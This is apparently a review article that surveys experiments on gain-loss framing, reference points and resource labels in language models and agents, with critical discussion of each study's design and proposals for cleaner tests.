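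The analysis plan for *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence* describes a 50-round investment game. Participants start with about $11 or $12. In each round they choose between a safe payoff and a risky one that pays either 45 cents more or 43 cents less, with a 49% chance of the higher amount. The two options pay almost the same on average, so a change in risk taking should reflect the person's attitude at that moment. The payoffs also shift by small random amounts from round to round, which lets the researchers separate the effects of the starting balance and the current balance from each other and from the effect of the person's earlier choices.

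One version of the game also shows a figure called "current earnings" that doesn't affect anyone's pay. The figure comes from an index fund that automatically invests the participant's money between rounds. If participants take more risk when a payoff falls below this figure, and raising the payoff and the figure by the same amount doesn't change their choices, then the figure has become their reference point. It hasn't if they respond only to the balance that affects their pay.

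## Single choices by language models under gain and loss wording

A language model that answers one question in a new conversation has no holdings or earlier results against which to measure gains and losses. If its choices shift reliably when the options are reworded, the wording must be the cause. Several research groups have therefore given models choices like the disease problem, in which Tversky and Kahneman found that rewording the options shifted students' choices by 50 percentage points.

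### Four stories with 600 units at risk

For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four stories that put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire, and a reserve fund of $600,000. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options save 200 on average. In the other two stories, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%.

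At first, the outbreak and fund stories used only gain wording, and the storm and wildfire stories used only loss wording, so a difference between the two pairs could have come from their topics. Chandramouli and Gernand added a version of each story with the opposite wording to remove this problem. The safe option in the outbreak story reads "200 people are saved for certain" in one version and "400 people will die for certain" in the other.

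The test covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These versions date from July 2024 to July 2025, 16 to 28 months before the test in November 2026. The models made 11,519 choices in all, each in a new conversation with the two options in random order. In some runs, a model could first open "information cards" with more detail about the options. The table gives the share of safe choices without cards and the wording gap at each card limit, calculated from unrounded shares.

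| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

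Without cards, all six models chose the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do. The wording changed Llama 4 Maverick's choices more than it changed those of the students in 1981. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the safe option most of the time under loss wording, where the value function from the first section predicts a preference for the gamble.

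The gap also depended on wording unrelated to gains and losses, so a gap measured with one text partly reflects how that text is phrased. Chandramouli and Gernand had another model paraphrase the original stories twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between the three versions by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent.

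Their prompt also told each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study". This wording may have affected the results, since *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no framing effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B unless the prompt names the experiment.

### Reading more before choosing

Each story had seven cards, on cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. A model saw the names of the cards, chose up to two, three or four to read, and then made its decision. Models nearly always opened as many as they could. The gap between gain and loss wording was smaller with cards than without them in 17 of 18 comparisons, but Chandramouli and Gernand could be confident that it lay within 10 points of zero in only two, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

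The cards mostly favour the safe option, so they could narrow the gap between gain and loss wording without making the models less sensitive to the wording. In the outbreak story, the gamble takes two weeks to work and has unknown side effects, while the safe programme starts immediately and has mild, familiar ones. Most models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so reasons against gambling could only change their answers under loss wording. The cards also mention both what is kept and what is lost, so a model that opens several of them sees both wordings whichever version it started with.

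Adding cards also introduced a second turn, because the model had to choose what to read before it answered. Some of the fall in the gap between zero and two cards may come from this extra turn. Between two and four cards the format stayed the same, and the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

The benefits card, the only one that favors the gamble, may explain the rise. GPT-4o-mini opened it in 41% of runs when it could open two cards and in 86% when it could open four. But GPT-4.1 went from opening it in 12% of runs to 82%, and its gap shrank. Measuring the effect of information by itself would require cards balanced between the two options.

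In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. In that version, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, while both chose it at least 96% of the time in every other version. The models may have recognised the famous disease problem or reacted to the word "die". A general shift of the reference point from nothing saved to everything saved should have affected the storm and the wildfire too.

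Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original stories to 198 students. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain stories than in the loss stories, while those who opened more cards showed no clear difference. The students saw each topic in only one wording, always saw the gain stories first, and chose how much to read, so the comparison does not show that reading more reduced the framing effect in people.

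### Reasoning models and conversational models

All six of those models answered directly. Chandramouli and Gernand turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning step. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, and conversational models mainly to reply. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two types and found a sharp difference.

The study tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven models were commercial systems or their close relatives: three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The other 13 were open-weight models from the Qwen and Olmo families, including six snapshots taken partway through Olmo 3's training. The newest models, such as GPT-5.1, are about a year old.

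Every model chose one gamble from each of the same three pairs. Each pair appeared once with amounts to win and once with the same amounts to lose.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

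Each model received 324 questions, ten times each. The set included two orders for the options, three ways of asking for an explanation, and versions that replaced the probabilities with lists of past payoffs.

The reasoning models chose almost like a risk-neutral calculator, which always picks the option with the better average outcome. Their choices correlated with the calculator's at 0.86 to 1.00, compared with less than 0.5 for the commercial conversational models. Human choices barely correlated with the calculator's (0.14). No commercial model closely resembled the people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.42.

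Ge and colleagues also report that wording hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. What this means depends on their measure. Let p be the share of times a model picks option A. Then:

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model scores 1 if it picks A among gains exactly as often as it rejects A among losses, so the measure rewards switching options when wins become losses. A risk-neutral model should switch, because the option with the higher average win also has the higher average loss. But the measure does not suit the disease problem, where the outcomes stay the same and a consistent model should give the same answer both times.

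In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 80% of respondents offered gains took the sure amount, and 92% of those facing losses gambled. The formula scores these choices at 1 − |0.80 − 0.92| = 0.88, which is high for famous evidence that people treat gains and losses differently. Someone who always takes the sure option scores 0, though they may simply dislike risk. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed less affected by framing than conversational models were, but the result is much less surprising given this formula.

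So the reasoning models' high scores follow from their risk neutrality. In all three pairs one option has the better average, and a model that calculates the averages and picks the better one will switch every time. The scores don't show how such a model chooses when the averages are equal, as they are in the disease problem.

The conversational models' low scores are also hard to interpret because their choices depended heavily on which option came first. A model that always picks the first option would get a frame consistency of 0 if each order is scored separately, so option order could explain some of the apparent sensitivity to gains and losses.

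The three pairs also cannot measure loss aversion because, like the disease problem, they never mix gains with losses. For the same reason, large wording gaps are compatible with the low fitted values of λ in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which range from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models.

### What mathematical training changes

Ge and colleagues compared closely related open-weight models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is trained for mathematics, chose far more like the risk-neutral calculator than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did, a conversational model of the same size. Its choices were also more regular. A prospect-theory formula with four adjustable numbers reproduced them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, against 0.64 for the conversational model. The reasoning and conversational versions of Qwen3-30B (0.99 and 0.57) and Olmo-3-7B (1.00 and 0.73) differed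 in the same way.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between reasoning and conversational models. Larger models also tended to come closer to the calculator, but small reasoning models came closer than some large conversational ones.

Olmo complicates this account. Its developers made the conversational version by continuing to train an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. That checkpoint already chose like a reasoning model when it read the probabilities, but the conversational version did not, so further training on conversation can apparently undo the effect. The later training stages, which used preferences between answers and automatically checked rewards, made little systematic difference.

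The pairs also don't show whether the training matters in itself or because it gets a model to calculate before it answers. Asking for an explanation partly tested this. A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the risk-neutral calculator, while a mathematical explanation often moved the conversational models away from it again. But the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could answer first and then justify its choice. A better test would require the calculation before the choice.

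### The same gamble as a list of past payoffs

People often learn about risks from experience rather than from stated probabilities. To imitate this, Ge and colleagues replaced each description with a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from the same gamble. Instead of "70% chance of $100", a model might get a list of $100 and $0 payoffs. They call the difference in behaviour between the two formats the description-history gap.

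When reading lists, every commercial model chose less like the risk-neutral calculator and moved towards the human choices. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a great deal. Most of the open-weight reasoning models also moved a long way, so reasoning models in general are not as stable as the best commercial ones. People, by contrast, chose more like the calculator when they saw lists.

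Some of these changes may be sensible. A list of 20 draws rarely has the same average as the gamble it came from. In the first pair, where the true averages are 33 and 32.64, the list for the better gamble has the lower average nearly half the time. In those cases, a careful reader of the lists would choose differently from a careful reader of the descriptions. The length of the lists cannot explain all of the changes, because the longest list takes up only a small part of what these models can take as input at once, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

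Conversational models changed their choices greatly when a list replaced a description, although this changed neither the gains and losses nor any level they might be counted from. If a model is this sensitive to presentation in general, a difference between its choices under gain and loss wording is weaker evidence that a reference point has moved.

### How the story changes the effect

A year earlier, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Kenneth Payne, 2025) had found large effects in reasoning models as well. Payne tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024 and the others in spring 2025.

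The models chose among three options that each average 0.5 points: a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. Payne put these options into stories about a merger, a change of career, a championship game and several international crises. Each story had one version about threats and one about opportunities, and each model answered each version 25 times. The table pools all five models.

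| Story | Safe, opportunity version | Safe, threat version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

The direction of the effect depends on the story. Threats led the models to take more risks in sport and territorial disputes and fewer in career decisions, but made little difference in business and trade. Payne emphasises the military stories, but the largest effect was in the sporting one, and the opposite effect for careers was as large as any in the military stories.

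He reads the results as evidence that models learn different attitudes to risk for different subjects from the way people write about them. That may well be right, but the two versions of a story also differ in their facts. In the opportunity version of the championship, the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the threat version the team is 15 points behind. Holding the opponent to half a point fewer would not help a team that far behind, and GPT-4o explained its choice of the all-out attack in almost those terms. A coach who only wanted to maximise the chance of winning would make the same choice without treating the outcomes as gains or losses.

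The border dispute has a similar problem. In one version, State B has occupied land that "rightfully" belongs to State A. In the other, State B's provocation gives State A an excuse to take more territory. A government might reasonably use force in the first case and negotiate in the second. The options hardly change, since both versions list the points of territory each choice would bring.

Payne found no consistent difference between models that reason and models that do not. On a scale where 2 is the largest possible shift towards risk, the championship moved o3 by 1.64 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.80, or 1.68 with thinking switched on. This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, but in their gambles one option always has a better average, which a model can find by calculating. Payne's options have equal averages, so the model needs some other reason to choose. In one run of a military story,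 o3 calculated that all three options average 0.5 and took the middle one, because negotiating would reward the other side's incursion. In another run, it did the same calculation and negotiated, because that was the only option with no risk of failure.

If this explanation is right, reasoning protects a choice from the effect of wording mainly when one option has a better average outcome. A direct test would be to run reasoning models on a single set of stories in which the sure amount is sometimes equal to the gamble's average and sometimes slightly above or below it.

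Payne also removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 only symbols, with a starting state either at the reference level or below it, and the same three options. When the prompt allowed the models to call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both chose the sure option in every valid run, regardless of the starting state.

Payne concludes that the framing effect comes from the language. But the symbolic prompt also supplied the value function, V(Δ) = Δ, which weighs gains and losses equally and ignores risk, and the models applied it correctly. A test of what they would do without words would have to leave the value function out. The forced choices are more informative, because they suggest that these two models pick the sure option when nothing else breaks the tie. GPT-4o also chose the sure option nearly every time under gain wording in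 Chandramouli and Gernand's test, so loss wording may work by moving a model away from this default.

### Personas and votes

Asking a model to play a particular person also affects its choices. Iwamoto, Ishihara and Ida (2025), in *Comparing Risk Preferences and Loss Aversion in Humans and AI*, surveyed 4,838 people across Japan and had an AI answer the same questions as each respondent, using personas based on details such as gender, age and income. With gains, the AI and the people were both risk-averse and made similar choices. With losses, the AI took more risks than the people did, and its answers varied more sharply with gender, age and income.

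The AI in that study was at least 16 months old by the end of 2026. Its behaviour fits the popular summary of prospect theory better than the behaviour of the people it was imitating. It may have learned common beliefs about how people react to losses, and about how men and women or rich and poor differ, more thoroughly than how people actually react. When Iwamoto and colleagues trained the AI further on the human choices, its choices became more like the human ones, most of all for losses. They revised the paper in July 2026 as *Comparing Risk Preferences and Reference Dependence in Humans and AI*.

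Other effects of wording have little to do with gains and losses. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked models to imagine a vote in which everyone picks A or B. People who pick A always survive, but people who pick B survive only if enough others also pick B. One prompt is written from the individual's side ("If you choose option A, you will survive"), while the other describes what happens to everyone if the majority picks A and if it picks B.

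The share choosing B rose from 7% to 97% in Claude models, from 2% to 67% in GPT models and from 11% to 100% in Llama models. Grok models changed least, from 35% to 53%. Wang and Zhang name only the model families, which also include DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen, so the ages of the versions are unknown. The totals also do not match the list of models. Each model answered each prompt five times, so 40 answers from Claude would require eight models, but the list has six.

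Even so, shifts of this size are unlikely to be chance. But they do not show that the reference point moved, because both prompts refer to living and dying. The first prompt explicitly describes A as safe, while a reader of the second has to work that out. The second also includes the fact that everyone survives if most people choose B, which makes B look like the cooperative answer. The facts that a prompt makes easiest to see can apparently determine which option a model chooses.

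Gain and loss wording also affects the advice models give users. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. The wording changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases, more than repeated runs of the same prompt did. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few turned a yes into a no.

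### Tests from late 2026

TypeSafe sells Jev, a model that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev returns a probability for each option rather than text, and its answer is the most probable option. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13.0 on a classic framing problem and an edited version of it between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

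Loss wording barely changed Jev's answers. In the classic problem, Jev chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. In the edited problem, it always chose the safe option. The probabilities behind those answers changed much more. In the classic problem, loss wording lowered the safe option's probability from about 95% to about 60%, which was still high enough for Jev to choose it nearly every time. In the edited problem, loss wording raised the safe option's probability by about 11 percentage points.

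Software that picked options at random in proportion to these probabilities would show a wording gap of 34 points in one problem and −11 in the other, while software that always took the likelier option would show almost none. Most of the other tests record only the letter of the chosen option, so they could miss a large shift in probability when a model strongly favours one option. The reversal between the two problems also counts against a simple shift in the reference point, which should change choices in the same direction in both problems.

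Jev is a specialised product, and there seem to be no comparable tests of gain and loss wording for the general-purpose models released in the second half of 2026. Those models may well calculate better than GPT-5.1 or o3, but better calculation would not determine which option they choose when the options have equal averages.

### Separating the reference level from the words

If wording moves a model's reference point, it should affect choices in a more specific way than these experiments have tested. Suppose a model counts lives saved as gains from nobody alive under gain wording, counts deaths as losses from everybody alive under loss wording, and has the value function from the first section. In the disease problem, it should then accept any sure option that saves more than about 172 people under gain wording, but only those that save more than about 222 under loss wording. The wording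 should therefore change its choice only when the sure option saves between about 172 and 222 people.

Chandramouli and Gernand always set the sure option at a third of the total, which falls inside that range. Testing sure options that save 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 lives would reveal much more. A model that only reacts to the words "will die for certain" might still choose the gamble at 300. A more sharply curved value function could also explain that choice, but it would have to fit the choices under gain wording too. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.88, the model would switch to the sure option at 333 lives saved under loss wording and at 67 under gain wording. If no single curve fits both switching points, something besides the reference point has changed.

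Another approach is to describe the options in the same words throughout and state the starting level separately. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) comes close to this with agents in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, but even without loss wording the agents bid 2.67 too little on average. One version of the prompt gave each agent a starting sum equal to the most the item could be worth and described the results as losses from that sum. Agents given this prompt bid even lower, 3.44 below the item's value on average, whereas simple loss aversion would make them bid higher to avoid losing. But the prompt also told them to think carefully about what they might lose, which alone could have made them more cautious.

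## How labels on a resource change what models risk

A resource label describes the status of a resource, such as money or a budget, without changing the amount. For example, a fund that is down $600 may have sold its losing shares or still hold them. A balance of $50 may be a gift or a week's pay. If an agent has used 400 of its 1,000 credits, its prompt can read "600 remaining" or "400 spent". To test whether labels affect risk taking, an experimenter offers the same gamble each time and changes only the label.

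If an agent cares only about its final wealth, the label on a resource makes no difference to how much it risks. The label can matter if it moves the agent's reference point, as settling a loss seems to do for people.

Labels often carry information. A fund can still recover a loss on shares it holds, but not on shares it has sold, so a sensible agent might treat the two losses differently. For a clean test, the next gamble has to be independent of the old position, and the agent's total has to be the same under both labels.

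### Open and settled losses

Imas found that people bet more after a paper loss and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this pattern in 25 language models. They wrote short stories in which a gambler had won or lost money and the account was either still open or already settled. Each of the 11 conditions had two versions, one giving the result as an amount and the other giving it relative to the balance. The models answered with two whole numbers: a wager for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preference for riskier slot machines, from 1 to 5.

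The final dataset has 54,450 responses, of which 53,547 contain a usable wager and 49,351 a usable risk preference. The table shows how the answers changed from the baseline, which is breaking even for open accounts and a small settled loss for settled accounts.

| Earlier result | Wager | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| Small open loss | lower | no clear change |
| Medium open loss | no clear change | no clear change |
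| Large open loss | higher | higher |
| Open gain | lower | higher |
| Medium settled loss | higher | no clear change |
| Large or extreme settled loss | higher | higher |

The models clearly responded to the stories, but not as people do. Walsh and Barkett emphasise that settled losses raised the models' wagers, whereas people tend to wager less after a settled loss. However, the main regressions compare settled accounts only with other settled accounts, and open accounts only with other open accounts. They show that models bet more after a large settled loss than after a small one, but not that settling a loss makes them bet more than leaving it open. A model that bet more after any large loss, whatever its label, would produce much the same results.

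A more direct test would subtract each model's wager after an open loss from its wager after a settled loss of the same size, since pooling 25 models could hide opposite reactions. After open gains, the models staked less money but preferred riskier machines, which is hard to describe as a simple rise or fall in their willingness to take risks.

### Reading a label and acting on it

Walsh and Barkett then ran a four-step test to look for the label inside Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. The model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers.

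1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an account was open or settled. The topics included casinos, investments, reimbursements, budgets and pay.
2. They recorded the activations at layer 18 for 756 pairs, averaged the settled and open prompts separately, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, pointing from "open" to "settled".
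3. They measured how far along this direction new prompts lay. If the direction tracks the label, the settled prompt in each pair should lie further along it.
4. While Gemma answered 648 prompts about wagers and investments, they added multiples of the direction to its activations. If the direction controls risk taking, pushing towards "settled" should move the bets one way and pushing towards "open" should move them the other way.

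The third step worked. The settled prompt lay further along in 91% of 756 new pairs and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It also lay further along in 26 of 28 pairs written by a different model, DeepSeek. The result was weaker for DeepSeek's 12 pairs about bets and investments. Nine of these came out right, and guessing would get at least nine right about 7% of the time.

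The fourth step mostly failed. The table shows the average change from Gemma's unaltered answers. The median change was zero in every row.

| Push | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk preference (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 towards open | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| 50 towards settled | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| 75 towards settled | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 towards settled | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| 150 towards settled | +12.80 | −0.080 |

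Wagers rose slightly with a push in either direction, which suggests that altering the activations disturbed the answers in general. Risk preference fell steadily as the push moved from "open" to "settled", as it would in people. But it fell by less than a fifth of a point in total, and Walsh and Barkett give no margins of error. Each comparison also excludes about a quarter of the prompts because Gemma did not give a usable answer.

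Comparing the two prompts in each pair gave a similar result. The gap between them along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in the wager (a correlation of 0.07) or in risk preference (0.001).

A language model keeps track of many features of a text because they help it predict the next word, but only some of them affect a given answer. Researchers can therefore read a label inside a model that does not act on it. Similarly, a bank may keep every borrower's birthday on file, but if it sets interest rates by income alone, editing a birthday will not change anyone's rate. The direction may also have picked up differences in phrasing between open and settled accounts, such as verb tense.

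Gemma struggled to use the label even when asked about it directly. It classified stories as "realized" or "paper" correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and answered "realized" in only 14% of cases. A push of 100 towards "settled" raised that share to 20%, and an equal push the other way lowered it to 12%. This check is only rough evidence because it used a slightly different direction and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

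Walsh and Barkett think the numbers in the prompt and the model's instruction-following habits probably determine the wager. The experiment altered only one layer of one small model, at the last fragment of the text, so the label could still affect bets in a way the experiment didn't test. But finding something that looks like a reference point in a model's activations is not enough to show that it influences the model's choices.

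### Rich and poor personas

A persona labels the whole situation. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each persona had its own balance and instruction.

| Persona | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds per session | Typical bet, as a share of the starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
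| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 5% |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 13% |

A winning bet paid double the stake. Bets won half the time on one machine and 35% of the time on another. On the third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model didn't know these odds. It played 50 sessions with each persona on each machine and could stop any time before round 50. The rounds in the table include the decision to stop. The rich persona placed only 16 bets of about $100 each in 150 sessions, while the poor persona often played all 50 rounds.

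Dubedy attributes this to prospect theory, arguing that the poor persona gambles because it sees itself as facing losses. But it has not lost anything when the session starts. If every persona counts from its current balance, all three have the same reference point, and under the value function from the first section, a double-or-nothing bet is worth taking only when the chance of winning is above about 69%. Two of the machines never reach that level, and the third reaches it only after six losses in a row. Prospect theory could explain the poor persona's bets only if the persona's reference point were above $50, perhaps at a comfortable standard of living, but the prompt gives no such figure.

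The instructions are a simpler explanation for the results. A slot machine is an unnecessary risk for almost anyone, so a model told to avoid unnecessary risk should leave at once. A model told to take calculated risks has a reason to keep playing when its only options are to play or stop. Dubedy replies that the instruction did not specify how long to play or how often to describe the strategy as risk-seeking. That is true, but the model's behavior is still a response to the instruction, even if a strong one. Dubedy also accepts that the model may be acting out stereotypes of rich and poor people.

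Behaviour within the sessions also favours this explanation. If the poor persona were trying to reach some level above $50, its attitude should have changed as its balance moved towards or away from that level. But its own risk ratings stayed almost the same from the first round to the last, and its bets hardly varied after winning or losing streaks. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of these sessions ended in a loss and the ratings may not reflect how the model chose.

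Dubedy suggests testing intermediate balances and scaling the permitted bets to match. That would help separate the effect of wealth from the effect of bet size, but separating either from the effect of the instructions would require giving each persona the other's instructions. If a poor persona with $50 then stops immediately when told to preserve its wealth, and a rich one with $10,000 plays on when told to take calculated risks, the instructions are responsible. A version with no instructions would show the effect of the persona alone.

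### Ownership and purchase prices

People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The standard explanation is that owners count giving it up as a loss. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for its buying and selling prices for the same ordinary objects. Its selling prices were lower than its buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern. Other reasoning models gave similar results, and rewording the task did not produce the human pattern.

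Loss aversion cannot explain this, because it raises selling prices. Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion when it accepted or refused coin flips that could win or lose money, but without loss aversion the two prices should be about equal. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful also teaches them to price fairly, so they ask for little as sellers and offer a lot as buyers. If so, their prices reflect ideas about how to treat a trading partner and are weak evidence about a reference point.

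*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also measures the effect by comparing the lowest price a model would accept with the highest it would pay, but neither price involves a gamble. To connect ownership with risk, an experimenter could tell a model that it holds $40 and may swap it for a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, or that it holds the coin flip and may swap it for $40. By the calculations in the first section, a person whose reference point is the $40 keeps it, and one who has come to expect the flip keeps the flip.

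The price an investor paid for a share can also act as a label, because it turns the current price into a paper gain or a paper loss. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated stock markets in which 20 or 24 language model agents traded with each other for 20 rounds. They used 14 models. The share was always worth 14 units of cash, because it paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest. The price an agent had paid for its shares did not affect their future payoffs. The agents still tended to sell shares that had gained value and hold on to those that had lost value, as human investors do.

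Their price forecasts do not obviously explain this. The agents expected recent price movements to continue, which is a reason to keep a share that has been rising. A reference point at the purchase price could plausibly explain it, but agents who paid different prices also traded at different times and often held different amounts of cash. A stronger test would change only the purchase price shown to an agent and keep its holdings and the market history fixed.

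### Tokens, computing power and energy

Agents mostly use computing power and text, so labels on these resources matter more in practice than labels on casino winnings. The closest test of such labels on recent models is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They gave models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens were points in a game. Some versions of the prompt included one of 30 added sentences, nine of which described the tokens' importance or use, for example that they "matter very little", "convert to compute credits for you" or "have no use".

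Mikaelson and colleagues then measured how much the added sentences changed the sure amount at which each model switched away from the flip. After excluding the fifth of the versions with the most unusual results, they found that this amount varied by 0.9 tokens in Claude Opus 5 and by 0.001 or less in GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The last three models seem to compare only the averages. But the excluded versions could include a few labels with large effects. Some of the added sentences also change what the tokens are worth, as does a separate test in which tokens earn the model extra processor cores. A model could therefore react cautiously in these cases without using a reference point.

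The same study includes stories about an AI system's own resources. In one, a data centre can have 95 megawatt-hours of energy a day for certain, or an even chance of 150 or 40. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated this choice much like a gamble with the same numbers and no story. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious about energy and computing power than would be expected from the numbers alone. Every version describes the energy as available, so the story tests how models treat energy but not whether they respond differently when it is described as left over or used up.

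Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, showed budget labels to agents that were repairing faulty programs with a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the main experiment, they ran each version of the prompt 544 times with the same limit, which was enough for about two attempts.

| Added to the prompt | Programs repaired |
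|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% |
| The size of the budget | 57.9% |
| An irrelevant sentence about the batch of tests | 60.7% |

In the third row, an unrelated sentence helped at least as much as telling the agent its budget, so the difference between the first two rows is not good evidence that knowing the budget helps. In a smaller test, a running message in the form "Budget remaining: 900 of 1,532 tokens" did no better than a neutral message, with 58.0% of programs repaired against 58.7%. Nabi and colleagues measured success, not risk taking, but their result matters for any test of labels, because comparing a labelled prompt with an unlabelled one may only measure the effect of adding a sentence. It is better to compare two labels of similar length.

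A budget message can also give an agent new information. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could estimate the budget they still needed to finish a task. Stronger agents were not necessarily much better at it (a correlation of about 0.35). An agent that has not kept an accurate count of how much it has used may sensibly change its plan when a message states how much is left.

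No one seems to have published an experiment that tests whether an agent gambles differently when the same budget is described as "remaining" or "spent", or when the same sum is called a windfall or wages. The budget experiment would be simple to run. An agent would have used 400 of its 1,000 credits and could save the rest for later tasks. It could finish the current task at a fixed cost, or use a method with an even chance of costing nothing or all 600 remaining credits. One prompt would read "600 of 1,000 credits remaining" and the other "400 of 1,000 credits spent", so both would contain the same information.

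Suppose "remaining" makes the agent count up from an empty budget and "spent" makes it count down from a full one. With the value function from the first section, the agent would then accept a fixed cost of up to about 327 credits under "remaining" and about 292 under "spent". A fixed cost of around 310 is the most informative because it lies between these limits and above the gamble's average cost of 300. An agent that compares averages would gamble under both wordings, while an agent whose reference point moved would pay the 310 under "remaining" and gamble under "spent".

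## Repeated play: how earlier wins, losses and goals change what models risk

An agent that makes many choices in a row builds up a session history that includes its earlier results, a balance that has risen or fallen, and perhaps a goal. Any of these could serve as a reference point, as earlier wins and losses seem to do for people. Researchers have studied such histories in models that play slot machines or trade in simulated stock markets, and in agents that trade for real users.

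### A slot machine that loses money

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), in which six models played a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and a model maximizing its average payoff would stop immediately. A game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 each round.

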